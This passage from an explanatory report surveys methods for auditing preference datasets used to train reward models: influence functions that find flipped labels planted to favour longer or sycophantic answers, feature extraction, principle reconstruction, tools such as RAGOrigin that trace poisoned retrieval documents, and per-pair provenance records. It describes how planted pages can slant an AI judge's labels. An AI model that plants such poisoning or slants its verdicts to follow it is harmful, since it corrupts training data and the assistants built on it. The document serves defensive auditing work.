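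To measure accuracy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and flipped some labels to favour longer or more sycophantic answers. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each version and ranked the pairs by influence. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one, where guessing would give 50%.

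| Planted bias | Labels flipped | Influence functions | Other ranking methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 6.56% | 80% | About 60% |
| Sycophantic answers | 4.17% | 71% | About 60% |

These results are useful for deciding which pairs to read first, but not for deleting pairs automatically. When Min and colleagues ranked pairs in the original Anthropic data by their effect on the preference for short answers, people judged 47 of the top 100 labels wrong and 38 correct. In a random 100, they judged 13 wrong.

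The method also depends on the validation set, so a developer must know which bias to test for. As few as 50 validation pairs were enough, but when the researchers took them from a different dataset, accuracy in the ranking test fell to 62%. The approximation may become less accurate in larger models. The researchers tested only two biases, both planted with flipped labels. Influence functions might also work on clean-label pairs, because they measure a pair's effect rather than whether its label is right, but this experiment didn't include any.

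### Describing in words what a dataset rewards

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) present a method that suggests possibilities to auditors who don't know what to test for. They compute an embedding for each of the two answers in a pair, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small neural network breaks each difference down into a few of 32 recurring features. A language model reads examples of each feature and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

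Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some of the features they found and, for each, the change in an answer's win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes (Stanford) | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Anthropic's data | Uncertainty or deflection | −14 |
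| Arena | Refusal | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 |

In the last result, answers lose heavily for supporting a particular cause, as they might if someone had planted a slant. It is more likely that people who ask for advice about a holiday or a purchase don't want unrequested environmental advice. The regression would give the same number in either case, so an auditor would have to read the pairs and find out who labelled them.

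After the Arena result, the researchers relabelled harmful examples in which users had voted against refusals. A model trained on the corrected data improved by 37% on a safety test without losing general performance. An auditor doesn't need to prove that users meant harm before correcting labels that make a model less safe.

However, 32 features can cover only common differences. They improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a full reward model did. A preference planted in 100 of 100,000 pairs would probably not get a feature of its own. An auditor could divide the dataset by subject and repeat the analysis on each part, but each part would have fewer examples to learn from.

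Other methods summarise a dataset as a list of written principles, but such a list predicts labels imperfectly, and the predictions depend on how it is applied. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models propose principles that explain the labels in three datasets, then used the principles to predict other labels. An AI judge that read the whole list was right 64.5% of the time. Giving each principle one vote was right 60.7% of the time, and the two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs.

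The disagreement arises because a list that asks for both accuracy and brevity doesn't specify which matters more. Models also interpret the same principle differently. Two models agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with 81% for the same model asked twice. Rewriting vague principles raised agreement between the two procedures to 78%. But even the improved lists predicted only about 65% of labels, so a reassuring list is little evidence about the rest.

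### Tracing an answer to a planted document

After an audit finds a suspicious pair, the developer needs to know what caused it. If an AI judge or a model writing answers used retrieval, the cause may be a retrieved document that isn't in the pair. Researchers have built tools that trace wrong answers back to such documents, but they have tested these tools on question answering, not preference labels.

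*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics as the first such system. When a user reports a wrong answer, RAGForensics retrieves the documents closest to the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one leads to that answer. It sets aside those that do and searches again, until every document in the results appears harmless.

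RAGOrigin, described by some of the same researchers in Zhang, Xin and colleagues' *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), uses scores instead of a direct question. It ranks the collection by similarity to the user's question and tests one small batch at a time, stopping when enough batches fail to reproduce the wrong answer. Each document in the tested batches then gets the score

responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3

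Similarity compares the embeddings of the document and the question. Relevance measures how well a language model can predict the question after reading the document, and influence measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. The software puts all three scores on a common scale and averages them. It then splits the documents into two groups by average score and treats the higher-scoring group as planted.

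Zhang and colleagues planted five documents per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million documents. Across nine kinds of attack, RAGOrigin, a method for finding planted documents, missed fewer than 1% of them and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones it examined. RAGForensics was almost as accurate against attacks that produced a false answer, but in tests on two of the collections it missed between 54% and 87% of the planted documents when the attack made the system refuse to answer.

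These tests began with answers that the researchers knew resulted from poisoning. In practice, a wrong answer may come from the model's own mistaken beliefs, and dividing documents into two groups always produces a suspicious group, so the developer first has to establish that a document was responsible. Someone also has to notice and report the wrong answer, but an AI judge's slanted verdict goes into a dataset that no user sees.

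Newer tools relax some of these requirements. TRACE, from *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), looks for planted documents without needing the wrong answer as input. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to find the exact passage responsible, which is harder in some collections than in others. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) also covers hidden marks that let a dataset's owner prove that a retrieval system has used it. All of this is easier if the developer has kept a copy of what the model read, because a search repeated six months later may return different pages, and a false page may have been corrected or removed.

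### A record for each preference pair

A useful provenance record would therefore preserve the conditions under which a pair was made. It could hold the following information:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answers | Who or what wrote each one, with the model version and its instructions |
| Documents | Address, time of collection, saved copy and digital fingerprint of each page |
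| Retrieval | The query, the collection searched and the order of the results |
| AI judge | Model version, rubric, verdict and any labelled examples it read |
| Human labeller | A code that identifies the person's other labels without revealing a name |
| Later edits | The old and new versions, with the date, the reason and who made the change |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same code, and changing a single letter changes it, so the developer can find every exact copy of a page, even at another address. Saving copies of the pages takes little storage, about 10 gigabytes if 100,000 pairs draw on a million different pages of 10 kilobytes each.

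The record would let a developer withdraw every pair that a bad document touched. In the earlier illustration, 200 of 100,000 pairs concerned one topic, retrieval returned a planted page for 180 of them, and the AI judge followed it in 144. Suppose the page falsely claims that a bicycle helmet failed a safety test, and the developer discovers this after building the dataset. The developer would take these steps:

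1. Search the records for the page's fingerprint, which finds the 180 pairs.
2. Search for other pairs whose judge read any of those 180 as labelled examples. Suppose this finds 45 more, on other brands of helmet.
3. Repeat the second step with the new pairs until it finds nothing more.
4. Set aside all 225 pairs and label them again without the page or the affected examples.

The 225 pairs are 0.2% of the dataset. Without the records, the developer could search the text for the helmet's name, but that would miss the 45 pairs about other brands. Otherwise, the developer would have to distrust every label the judge produced. The developer also needs to know which training runs have used each pair, because a reward model trained on the bad pairs may have shaped several assistants, and each would need checking or retraining.

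### What existing records and rules cover

Existing efforts mostly document whole datasets. Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets and found that hosting sites often omitted or misstated the licences. A developer can learn from such a record that a preference dataset draws on Reddit, but not which comment produced which preference pair.

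Some publishers digitally sign their datasets so that downloaders can check that the files are the ones the publisher signed. This protects against someone changing the data between publisher and developer, but not against a planted comment that was already in the data when the publisher signed it.

Official guidance comes closer to recommending a record for each preference pair. *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that organisations track where their data came from, verify it with fingerprints and signatures, and log changes in a signed record that nobody can rewrite. This would cover the documents and the later edits in the table above. The guidance is voluntary and addresses AI data in general, so a developer would have to add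 details specific to preference training, such as the labelled examples a judge read.

The European Union's rules are binding but less detailed. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template requires providers to name large public datasets and, for most companies, to list the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content. An obscure site with a planted page would probably not be listed, and if the page were on a large site, only the domain would appear. The summary can show outsiders which kinds of sources a company uses, but only the company's own records could identify the affected preference pairs.

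Even a complete record shows only where a text came from, not whether its author was honest. The journalist's invented ranking of hot-dog eaters could have an accurate address, a correct time stamp and a valid fingerprint. An attacker can also plant a comment on a popular forum or bribe a trusted annotator. A dishonest publisher can even invent the record, and signing it would prove only that the publisher had signed it.
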